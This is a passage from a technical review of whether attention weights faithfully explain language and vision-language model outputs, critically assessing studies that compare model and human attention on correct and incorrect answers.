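In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in how much tokens contributed to a layer's output. Leaving out the first token of each text raised this to 45%, and multiplying the weights by the cosine raised it further, to 83%.

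### Attention sinks

The first token makes such a difference because language models often give it a large share of the weight, whatever the token is. Researchers call such an element an attention sink. The weights in a head must sum to 1, so a head whose output wouldn't be useful can't set them all to zero. It can get almost the same result by putting most of its weight on an element with a near-zero value. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that this produces a negligible update.

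*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) gives the example of a head in the first layer of the language model Gemma 7B that seems to respond only when the previous token is an apostrophe. In that head, the apostrophe has the longest value vector, and the start-of-text marker, which serves as the sink, has the shortest.

Attention sinks also occur in images. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, counts background patches among them and reports that sinks have small values in vision transformers as well as in language models. A map of raw attention weights may therefore highlight a blank wall, where nobody looks, and the resulting mismatch with human attention would have little to do with what the model used to answer.

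Sinks do have some effect on a model's predictions. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in most layers of Llama, the model's predictions became steadily worse. They found that this vector points slightly against those of the other tokens, and they argue that it cancels the noise that would otherwise build up from many small attention weights. Even so, a sink's effect has little to do with the meaning of its token.

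### Mixing between layers

In the first layer of a transformer, the fifth position represents the fifth word. Each layer then adds information from other positions, so a large attention weight on the fifth position in a late layer applies to a mixture of information from several words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found strong mixing from the third layer on, although the original word could often still be recovered from its position.

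In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) compared attention weights with each word's effect on a model's prediction. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the verb following a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" would be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct verb form changed. The rank correlation between attention weights and the changes in probability was 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. The weights in the last layer, which is closest to the output, were a poor guide to which words the prediction depended on.

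### The 2019 debate

Researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's output before most of this was known. The main papers of 2019 used older types of network, mostly recurrent ones that read a text in sequence and then apply one or two attention layers.

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

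For the first, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On posts about hockey or baseball, both were around 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65, probably because a recurrent network's representation of a word also contains information from the words around it.

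For the second, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and often the prediction barely moved, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification), and found very different weights for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the network gave the same score of 0.01 (strongly negative). The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few specific words determine it.

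*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) used a less demanding standard, testing only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. It ignored any mixing of information between words before that layer. The networks sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings. Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero one after another, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and counted how many they had to remove before the decision changed.

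Removing the single highest attention weight usually did not change the model's decision. Removing weights from highest to lowest often changed the decision sooner than removing them at random, but ordering them by gradients was usually faster still. In every network whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. In networks without such an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

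The gradient order had a built-in advantage because it estimates how the decision responds to each weight, which is nearly what the test measures. So the result shows that better rankings than the raw weights exist, but the weights still have some value. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their experiments with altered attention weights. The part of a network that computes these weights is trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. The existence of alternative weights is also unsurprising, since the network combines one weight per word into a single score and an average film review has 179 words.

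They first set all the attention weights equal. On one news task, the F1 score hardly fell, from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights on that task could not show whether attention explains the model's predictions. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points. For records without diabetes, the weights varied so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights looked less unusual.

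Next they trained complete adversarial networks to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, which partly supports Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, an adversary scored 0.906 against the original's 0.902, and the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between their weights was 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). But a single adversary trained for all texts could not move its weights as far from the original's as Jain and Wallace had by changing the weights for each text separately.

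Finally, they fed fixed weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation and compared F1 scores. The adversarial weights came from a more extreme adversary.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
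| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights pick out useful words, and the adversarial weights do much worse except on the anaemia task. This shows that the words are informative about the correct label, but the original network could still have relied on other words. The test is therefore weaker evidence about what produced the network's predictions.

Both sides eventually agreed that very different attention weights can accompany the same prediction. Jain and Wallace concluded from this that nobody can say the network made a prediction because it attended to certain words. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be one explanation even if it isn't the only one.

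How a model is trained also affects whether its attention shows what it used. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that shuffling a sentiment classifier's attention weights lowered its score by 5.0 points after ordinary training, but by 15.6 points after training that also required the network to predict masked words. It is less clear how far any of this applies to current models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the debate was based largely on encoder models doing classification.

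### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the disagreement was about what an explanation is for. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Researchers had often conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust it without good reason.

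Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people don't know how the model reached its output. They also rule out human labels of the correct evidence. A good explanation method has to explain wrong answers as accurately as right ones, but these labels reward it for showing what the model should have done.

Attention alignment measures agreement with people, so it is a measure of plausibility. Choosing a mapping method by its alignment, as Kou and colleagues recommend, can therefore hide the mismatch that a researcher is looking for. Suppose a classifier recognises trains by their tracks. One mapping method correctly highlights the tracks, while another tends to highlight the largest object, whatever the classifier used. People look at the train, so the second method has better alignment. If a researcher chose it for that reason and the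 classifier then labelled a picture of an empty track "train", alignment would still be excellent, provided that people also looked at the largest object in that picture.

*GLIMPSE* (2025), which introduces a mapping method for VLMs, similarly points out that scoring maps by their agreement with people can penalise a method for correctly following a model's hallucination. But maps that agree with people can also be faithful to the model. The same study removed image patches in the order of their importance on each map and measured how quickly the model's confidence in its answer fell, with lower scores meaning a faster fall. Human attention maps scored 0.85, 0.71 and 0.59 in three settings, while the model's raw attention scored 0.90, 0.81 and 0.72. The human maps contained no information about the model, yet they predicted what it needed better than its own attention weights did. Presumably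 the model often relied on the same regions as people, but we can't tell much from these scores about the cases where it didn't, which are the ones that matter for the error claim.

### Repairing attention maps

Multiplying weights by vector length or direction deals with the problem of values, but it still describes only one layer at a time. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer $\ell$, rollout averages the attention weights over heads into a matrix $W_\ell$. It then mixes this equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the shortcut that carries each position's own vector forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

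$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

In an example with two words and two layers, the first position in layer 1 gives 20% of its weight to itself and 80% to the second position, which splits its own weight evenly between the two. After mixing in the shortcut, the first position holds 60% of word one and 40% of word two, and the second holds 25% and 75%. In layer 2, the first position gives 90% of its weight to itself, which the shortcut raises to 95%. Raw attention in layer 2 would put word one's share at 90%. Rollout puts it at $0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.25$, or about 58%.

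On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the blanking test from 0.29 to 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, reached 0.70. It treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much can flow from each word to the output. However, on a sentiment task with a pretrained model, the last layer's correlation with gradients was only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

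Rollout ignores the value vectors and assumes that the shortcut contributes half. In models that generate text, it also favours early tokens, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout is not specific to an answer, which is a bigger problem for a study of errors. If a model gives similar probabilities to "cat" and "dog", rollout produces one map for both.

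Gradient-weighted attention scores input tokens using both the attention weights and how the model's output responds to changes in them. The version in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2026) picks the output tokens to explain, computes how the model's loss on them changes with each attention weight, and sets negative gradients to zero. It then multiplies the attention weights by the remaining gradients and passes the result through the layers to get a score for each input token. Researchers can compute these scores for the answer the model gave, whether right or wrong. However, the gradients describe only small changes around the current attention weights, so they may not show what would happen if part of the image were removed.

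### Tests on current models

There is now good evidence that some measures are more faithful than raw attention weights in language models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by several measures, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and measured how much worse the predictions became. They spared the sinks, whose removal does disproportionate damage. Raw attention was the least faithful measure. Adding vector length helped, and adding direction helped most. This test probably favours measures that include value vectors, but the contribution measure also preserved accuracy best on separate question-answering tests. Attention weights alone may still be enough if researchers summarise them well. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score tokens by how consistently they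 receive the highest attention across layers, and report faithfulness comparable to that of more complex methods.

Results for VLMs are more mixed. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, studied VLMs that answer questions about chest X-rays. They covered the image one cell at a time on a 16 × 16 grid, recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened, and correlated these changes with its attention. The correlation was −0.10 for the medical model MedGemma and −0.12 for the general model Qwen3-VL, which was tested on a coarser grid. A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so it hardly relied on the image and its attention could reveal little about such reliance.

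Correcting raw attention with rollout or gradient weighting did not help. When Sadanandan and Behzadan counted changes in MedGemma's preference in either direction, the correlation was −0.26 for both raw attention and rollout, and −0.24 for gradient-weighted attention. Attention was also lower inside the boxes radiologists had drawn than in boxes placed at random far away. Background sinks could explain this, but that is a guess.

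These results give good reason to distrust the maps, but they don't show that the correlation between attention and the effect of covering a patch is reliably negative. On a second set of X-rays, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. Covering one small patch may also have little effect when the signs of a disease extend over many. The maps from two X-ray classifiers, used as controls, matched the radiologists' marks, so the localisation scores work. But no control was reported for the correlation with patch covering. In another perturbation test, a classifier's map beat a random one by only 0.024, and the VLMs' effects were at most that size.

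*Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) identifies a wider problem with such tests. A VLM can often answer from the question alone, so hiding the tennis racket in a picture may leave its answer of "yes" unchanged. A map that highlights the racket would then score lower on the test, which it may not deserve. The model may have used the racket even though it could also have answered from the text alone, or it may never have used the racket. Removing one input cannot distinguish these cases.

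Ky and colleagues instead measured how much the important parts of image and text achieve together beyond what each achieves alone. If $f$ is the model's confidence, the basic quantity is

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{image only}) - f(\text{text only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

They averaged this over different amounts of revealed and hidden input, for three VLMs and three benchmarks. Random maps scored 0.073, rollout 0.101, and AttnLRP, a method that traces the output score back through the attention layers, 0.102. Two methods designed for VLMs scored only 0.081. Ky and colleagues suspect that these two work like object detectors, highlighting what people expect to see. If so, they would score very well in a comparison with human attention.

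Rollout ranked near the top in this benchmark, did no better than raw attention on X-rays, and did worse than raw attention in the *GLIMPSE* tests. The studies differ in models, tasks and definitions of faithfulness, and it is hard to say which difference matters most. A map's results in one setting are therefore weak evidence of its faithfulness in another.

Some attention does show what a model used. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a vision-language model with a component that finds relevant image regions. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5% when the regions this component weighted most were hidden, but only to 77.7% when the same number of random regions were hidden.

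### Faithfulness and the error claim

A map can predict errors without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. A reader would learn nothing about the model's reasoning from these maps but could use them to spot every error. Real attention could show a less extreme version of this pattern. If a model's weights shift towards sinks whenever an item is difficult, poor alignment with human attention will predict errors even though the weight on the sinks did not cause them.

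A faithful map can also fail to predict errors. If a model uses the right part of a chart but misreads the number, a faithful map will highlight that part whether the answer is right or wrong. Liu and colleagues found that VLMs often attend to the evidence while answering incorrectly, which suggests that such errors are common, although raw attention can't establish that the model used what it attended to.

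This affects how to read comparisons of right and wrong answers. If an unfaithful map shows no difference between them, the model may still have relied on the wrong regions when it erred. If the map shows a difference, it may help warn of errors, but blaming them on misplaced attention requires separate evidence that the map is faithful. That evidence should come from the wrong answers, because a method that is faithful on average may still be unfaithful for those answers.

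## Right and wrong answers compared on text and code

Only a few studies of text and code have compared how well a model's attention matches human attention when the model answers correctly and when it answers incorrectly. Most of them report a closer match for correct answers, for at least some of the models tested. But the correct and incorrect answers tend to come from different kinds of items, and in several of these studies that difference alone could produce the gap.

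### Database questions

A text-to-SQL model turns an ordinary question into a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023) suspected that such models go wrong partly because they neglect words that people attend to. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, they tested this on SmBoP, a model that builds a query by combining small pieces into larger ones. They used 200 questions from Spider, a benchmark of about 10,000 questions on databases from many fields. SmBoP had answered 140 correctly and 60 incorrectly, in line with its usual success rate.

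Two people proficient in SQL read each question together with the correct query and marked the words that contribute to the query, leaving out words such as "all" and "the". After three rounds of marking and discussion, their agreement was 0.67 on Fleiss' kappa, which is interpreted like Cohen's. Because they could see the correct query, their marks are an evidence region for the right answer. Such marks are suitable for studying errors after the fact, but a system meant to catch errors in new queries would need marks made without seeing the correct query.

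The team made the model's map with a form of BERT masking, the word-replacement method. They judged that neither attention weights nor gradients would represent the whole system, because SmBoP also uses fixed rules to discard invalid queries. They then took the $K$ highest-scoring words and computed their coverage (recall) of the marked words.

Ning and colleagues tried each $K$ from 1 to 20. Coverage was significantly higher for correct queries at every value, with a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at $K = 6$. They concluded that errors are "highly correlated with attention misalignment".

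The perturbation method is a reasonable choice because it measures effects on the output, but it also makes the result less surprising. Suppose a user asks for students who live in Haiti or have a certain phone number, and the model's query leaves out the phone number. Replacing the word "phone" probably won't change the query, so the word gets a low score and coverage falls. Low coverage here is nearly a restatement of the error, and we can't tell from it whether the model overlooked the word or took it in but failed to turn it into SQL.

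### Chance and question length

Random selection provides a baseline for judging the overall match. Picking $K$ words at random from a question of $N$ words would give an expected coverage of $K/N$, however many words the annotators marked. The questions have 12 words on average.

| Words picked | Reported coverage, all 200 questions | Random picks from a 12-word question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 8.3% |
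| 2 | 23.1% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 33.3% |
| 6 | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 60.1% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 83.3% |

SmBoP's one or two most influential words are marked more often than chance would predict. By the sixth word this advantage is gone, and after that the model does worse than random picking, so many marked words are near the bottom of its ranking. The chance column is approximate because the questions vary in length, but at six words this variation would raise chance slightly.

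Ning and colleagues emphasise a different figure, the 77.6% coverage at 12 words, and call it consistent with the model's 70% accuracy on the sample. The two numbers are unrelated. Picking 12 words covers all of any question with 12 words or fewer, so coverage ought to be high whatever the model does. Yet 77.6% is strangely low. If half the questions had 12 words or fewer, coverage on the longer half would have to average about 55%.

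Chance-level coverage on average doesn't rule out a real difference between right and wrong answers, since coverage could be above chance for the right ones and below it for the wrong ones. The more serious problem is that chance coverage, $K/N$, falls as the question gets longer. The study's examples of easy, medium and hard Spider questions have 8, 16 and 20 words, so six random picks would cover on average 75%, 38% and 30% of the marked words. If harder questions are longer and SmBoP fails on them more often, its wrong answers will have lower coverage even if its map is random.

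The difference in length need not be large. Suppose the questions answered correctly average 11 words and the others 14, for an overall average of about 12. Six words picked at random would cover roughly 55% of the marked words in the first group and 43% in the second. With 140 questions in one group and 60 in the other, that 12-point gap could well produce a p-value as small as the reported one.

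The study does not control for length, and one of its own results suggests that length matters. The gap was still significant at $K = 20$. Any question of up to 20 words has complete coverage at that point, so the whole difference must come from questions longer than 20 words. In a sample that averages 12 words there can't be many of these. The likeliest explanation is that they were concentrated among the wrong answers. (This assumes that the team computed coverage as they describe, which the odd figure at 12 words gives some reason to doubt.)

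There is also direct evidence that the errors depend on the question. In a larger test, 82.4% of SmBoP's 431 wrong queries were on questions that other models also got wrong. Some of those questions may be ambiguous or need several tables, and a model could get them wrong regardless of where its attention went.

A fairer analysis would be easy. It could set $K$ to the number of words the annotators marked, as the study first defines it, instead of the fixed $K$ used in the reported results. Chance coverage would then equal the marked share of the question, which has no built-in tendency to fall with length. Subtracting $K/N$ from each score would also help, as would comparing right and wrong answers to questions of the same length.

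Two smaller details make the result harder to assess. The study first reports 60 wrong answers, but its later analysis of error types covers "all 40 incorrectly solved tasks" without explaining the other 20. The study also says that at $K = 6$ coverage never exceeded 0.67 when the query was correct, and that this suggests low alignment contributes to errors. That inference would make more sense for incorrect queries, so "correct" may be a mistake for "incorrect".

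Ning and colleagues tested whether misalignment was associated with particular mistakes, such as joining the wrong tables or sorting in the wrong direction. Average alignment ranged from 0.19 to 0.34 across 13 error types. They found no significant difference, but with only 40 queries spread over those types, they were very unlikely to find one. The lowest average, 0.19, is for errors in the LIMIT clause, which sets how many rows to return, and SmBoP made only one such error in all 431 wrong queries. Examining errors individually may be more useful than averaging by type. Kou and colleagues did this for 211 errors in generated code and could explain 27% of them by patterns in the model's attention.

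The text-to-SQL result is consistent with the item-level claim, but a difference in question length could explain it about as well. Reanalysing the same 200 questions would probably show which explanation is right.

### Film plots

*Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sood, Tannert and colleagues, 2020) used plot summaries from MovieQA, a dataset of five-option multiple-choice questions about films. Text length is less of a worry here because the summaries were all about 200 to 250 words long.

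The team tracked the eyes of 23 native English speakers and calculated each word's share of their total gaze on the text. They compared these shares with the attention of three kinds of model. One used an LSTM, another used a convolutional network (CNN), which combines neighbouring words, and the third was XLNet, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text. For each kind, the team averaged the attention of the nine best versions. They then computed the KL divergence between the human and model shares for each of 32 texts, and correlated it with how many of the nine versions answered correctly.

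| Model type | Accuracy on MovieQA | Correlation between divergence and number correct |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 (p < 0.001) |
| CNN | 82.6% | −0.72 (p < 0.001) |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 (p = 0.381) |

A negative correlation means that more versions of the model were right on texts where its attention was closer to human attention. The first two correlations are very strong for this kind of research. Sood and colleagues conclude that the relationship holds for the LSTM and CNN models but not for XLNet. The way they chose the texts undermines both parts of that conclusion.

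They chose 16 texts on which most of the LSTM and CNN models had failed and 16 on which most had succeeded, rather than a random sample. At the models' normal accuracy, texts of the first kind would make up perhaps a sixth of a random sample, not half. This selection makes the correlation look stronger than it would be in ordinary use, and makes it largely a comparison of two groups of texts. If each text counted only as a success or a failure, and all 16 failures had higher divergence than all 16 successes, the rank correlation would be −0.87. A value of −0.73 therefore means that the two groups differed a lot in divergence, but they may also differ in other ways, such as in how much inference the question requires.

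The hard and easy texts also had different readers. Eighteen people read the hard texts, in sessions that mixed three tasks: answering with the text in view, answering from memory, and writing an answer without options. Five new people read the easy texts and did only the first task. The analysis uses only the first task for both sets, but someone who had just answered from memory might read the next text more thoroughly. That difference in human reading habits would then appear as a difference in alignment.

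People answered 93–100% of questions correctly on the hard texts and 95% on the easy ones, so the texts that were hard for the models weren't noticeably hard for people. This counts in favour of the result, because it makes it less likely that confusion led to poor readers' maps for the hard texts. Readers may still have had to check more places in those texts to answer as accurately.

The problem with XLNet is that it made hardly any errors. The hard texts were hard for the LSTM and CNN models, and none were chosen because XLNet failed on them. The study reports in one place that most XLNet versions answered correctly and in another that all nine always did. The second statement can't be literally true, because a correlation requires some variation, but the variation was evidently very small.

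With so little variation, even a perfect relationship would look weak. If XLNet had trouble with only the text with the highest divergence, the rank correlation across the 32 texts would be −0.30, which is not significant for a sample of that size. If it had trouble with only the two texts with the highest divergence, the correlation would be −0.42. A result of −0.16 is therefore very weak evidence that attention and errors are unrelated in XLNet. A proper test would need texts that XLNet gets wrong. XLNet's accuracy is 91%, so the full dataset must contain plenty of them.

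The attention maps also aren't equivalent across models. The team used the attention weights on words for the LSTM and CNN models, but only the last of 24 layers for XLNet. Abnar and Zuidema found that last-layer attention can be a poor guide to what a transformer used. XLNet might therefore have shown no relationship even with more errors to study.

### Naming methods in code

Programmers are a good comparison for models because both can do exactly the same task. In an experiment first published in 2021 and presented in *Thinking Like a Developer* (Pradel and Paltenghi, 2023), people and models read the body of a Java method and had to supply its name. The 250 methods came from 10 software projects. The code stayed blurred until a participant moved the mouse or cursor over it, and 91 participants produced 1,508 attention records.

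The two models, a CNN and a transformer, each have regular attention, which combines information from the code, and copy attention, which selects words in the code to reuse in the method's name. The comparison is between the average rank correlation of each model's attention with people's on all methods and the average on the methods it named fairly accurately (an F1 score of at least 0.5).

| Model and kind of attention | All methods | Accurately named methods |
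|---|---|---|
| CNN, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| CNN, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

All four rows fit the claim. The gaps between accurate and inaccurate names must be wider than the table shows, because the first column includes the accurate names too. For example, if 40% of the CNN's names were accurate, its regular attention would average about −0.03 on the inaccurate ones, and the gap would be 0.27 instead of 0.16.

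But Pradel and Paltenghi also report that the models did worse on non-trivial methods, so the accurately named ones are probably simpler on average. For example, a method that only returns a customer's address is very likely named "getAddress", and "address" is about the only word in it worth looking at, for a person or a model. Agreement and accuracy would both be high because the method is simple. These averages can't separate the effect of simplicity from a real benefit of looking where humans look.

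The transformer's regular attention had a correlation of 0.02 with human attention, even on the methods the model named well. An accurate answer may therefore need little alignment with people's attention.

The length of code can affect the human side of the comparison too. In *Where to Look When Repairing Code* (Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel, 2023), 27 developers fixed bugs in short Java programs with the faulty line highlighted. The longer the program, the larger the share of attention they gave to the code around that line (a rank correlation of 0.37). SequenceR, one of the two repair models studied, gave 67% of its attention to the faulty line on average, compared with 37% for the developers. If a model always concentrated on the faulty line, its attention would match the developers' less closely as programs got longer, even though its own behaviour stayed the same. If longer programs are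 also harder to fix, the mismatch would appear to predict the model's failures.

Not every study of code found a link. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code* compared programmers' eye movements with a perturbation-based map of models' attention as both programmers and models summarised code. Models whose attention was closer to the programmers' did not seem to write better summaries. The task resembles naming methods, but the studies measured both human and model attention differently, so it's hard to say why their results disagree.

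### Questions about code

In a later paper, *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) used an eye tracker and larger language models. They wrote 15 questions, such as what would happen if a certain function call were left out, about five programs. They translated the programs into Python, C++ and C#, which made 45 tasks. Twenty-five developers at a large software company produced 92 usable recordings, each for one task. Three models, CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J, answered every task three times. Human graders rated almost 70% of the developers' answers as at least partly correct, compared with 36–39% of the models' answers.

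The team compared how well developer and model attention agreed when both were right and when both were wrong. For InCoder, agreement was higher when both were right (p = 2.23 × 10⁻¹¹). For CodeGen and GPT-J, the difference was not significant.

One clear result and two nulls would be mixed evidence at best, and InCoder's result is less clear than its tiny p-value suggests. Paltenghi and colleagues treated every pairing of a developer's recording with a model's answer as a separate observation. With 92 recordings and three answers per task, there are up to 276 pairs, but these come from at most 45 tasks built on five programs. Pairs for the same task share the same code and question, so a t-test that assumes they are independent will give a p-value that is much too small.

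A more basic problem is how the team built the model maps. The maps use only the attention between tokens in the prompt (the code and the question). Tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so that attention is fixed before the model starts its answer. All three answers to a task therefore have the same map, even if one is right and the other two are wrong. The comparison can detect that agreement is higher for some tasks or developers than for others, but not that a model attends to the wrong place on the occasions when it errs.

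One difference between tasks is programming language. For InCoder and CodeGen, agreement with developers was significantly higher on C# than on Python or C++. The models' success rates varied between languages by up to 13.3 percentage points. If InCoder did best in C#, that alone could produce higher agreement among its right answers.

The choice of cases is also a problem for the claim. When developer and model are both wrong, the developer's gaze is a poor standard for where to look, and low agreement may only mean that they went wrong in different places. A more relevant comparison would include only developers who answered correctly and measure whether the model agrees with them less when it is wrong. That requires cases in which the developer was right and the model wrong, which this test leaves out.

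### Current language models

All of these models are old. XLNet dates from 2019, CodeGen from 2022, and the naming models from 2016 and 2020. The strongest language models of 2026 make far fewer errors on tasks like these, and their remaining errors may have different causes. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that uses human attention maps to compare a current language model's right and wrong answers on text or code, though one may exist. Researchers still collect the gaze data such a study would need. For example, in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, Su and McMillan (2026) trained a language model's attention to match programmers' gaze, but they aimed to predict where programmers look, not when models fail.

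The nearest recent test has no human attention maps, but it controls for length, which the text-to-SQL study does not. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models often answered no when X was false, apparently because they checked the fact instead of answering the question.

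For each of 500 false claims, Nguyen and Salim measured how much of the attention of the prompt's last token fell on the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. They then compared right and wrong answers, first directly and then with a regression that holds the length of the claim constant. These are the results for five of the ten models:

| Model | Share on claim, right answers | Share on claim, wrong answers | Difference at equal length (percentage points) |
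|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8% | 7.1% | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3.5% | 5.7% | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.0 |

The models gave the claim more attention when they were wrong. The difference was significant in all ten models except Llama 3.2 3B, and it remained significant in the other nine after adjusting for length. The adjustment removed roughly a third of the gap in Qwen 3.5 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

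Nobody has measured where people look in this task, so it is unclear whether this result supports the hypothesis about human attention. People might notice that the question repeats the statement and skim the claim, which would make the models' attention less human-like when the models err. Or people might read a strange false claim with special care. Claims also differ in ways other than length. A blatantly false claim may both attract more attention and make the model more likely to fact-check it. The average also includes every head, so a small shift of weight away from attention sinks would raise the share of all the other text, including the claim.

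Current models that write out their reasoning can attend to their own words as well as to the question. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) examines this in an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on school mathematics problems. The model often begins by restating the problem. Over the first 32 tokens of the answer that followed, it attended more to this restatement in correct solutions than in wrong ones, and the difference was significant at 10 of the 32 positions. At 22 positions, it attended significantly more to the original question when the solution was wrong. In one correct solution, the attention to the restatement concentrated on the key numbers and on words such as "eggs", which are probably the words a person would mark.

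If researchers had asked people to mark the important words in the original question and then measured the model's attention to those words, the wrong solutions could easily have scored as better aligned. The model had the same information in two places, and the human map would have covered only one. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025) reports that language models give substantial attention to the second fact in a two-step chain even when their written reasoning never mentions it. That attention would count as good alignment with a human map of the text, although the model may not have used the fact.

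## Right and wrong answers compared on images

Studies of images include more recent vision-language models (VLMs) than studies of text and code do. The older image studies mostly find a weak link between how closely a model's attention matches human attention and whether it answers correctly. Several newer ones find that models can attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly.

### Gaze on the question and the picture

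Sood and colleagues gave each item in VQA-MHUG two alignment scores, one for the question and one for the picture. Each score is the rank correlation between a model's attention weights and people's averaged gaze. The team tested five models that won or came second in a yearly question-answering competition between 2017 and 2020. They trained each model twelve times and averaged the nine best runs.

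The competition's benchmark, VQAv2, gives an answer 0.3 points for each of ten annotators who gave the same answer, up to a maximum of 1, so an answer can be partly right. Sood and colleagues used ordinal logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a higher score change with each predictor. The predictors were text alignment, image alignment and their interaction, which tests whether one kind of alignment matters more when the other is high.

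| Model | Accuracy | Image alignment | Text alignment | t-value, image | t-value, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | 70.2% | 0.509 | −0.059 | −8.32 | −4.60 |
| MCAN, object boxes | 67.2% | 0.602 | −0.042 | 0.21 | −5.50 |
| Pythia | 66.0% | 0.584 | 0.251 | −1.83 | −2.83 |
| BAN | 65.9% | 0.582 | −0.132 | −3.62 | −2.20 |
| MFB | 65.1% | 0.530 | 0.225 | −0.05 | −3.32 |

In the study, a negative t-value means that a model is less likely to be right when its alignment is lower. Text alignment significantly predicted accuracy for all five models, and image alignment did so for three (MCAN with grid features, BAN and Pythia). Pythia's image result is significant only in a one-sided test, because its t-value is smaller in magnitude than the roughly 1.96 needed for the usual two-sided test. Under the two-sided test, image alignment significantly predicted accuracy for two of the five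 models.

A t-value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. It shows how confidently we can say an effect isn't zero, but not whether the effect is large. Standard errors shrink as the sample grows, so an effect that gives a t-value of 2 with 1,000 items would give about 4 with 4,000. VQA-MHUG has 3,916 usable items, enough to detect very small effects.

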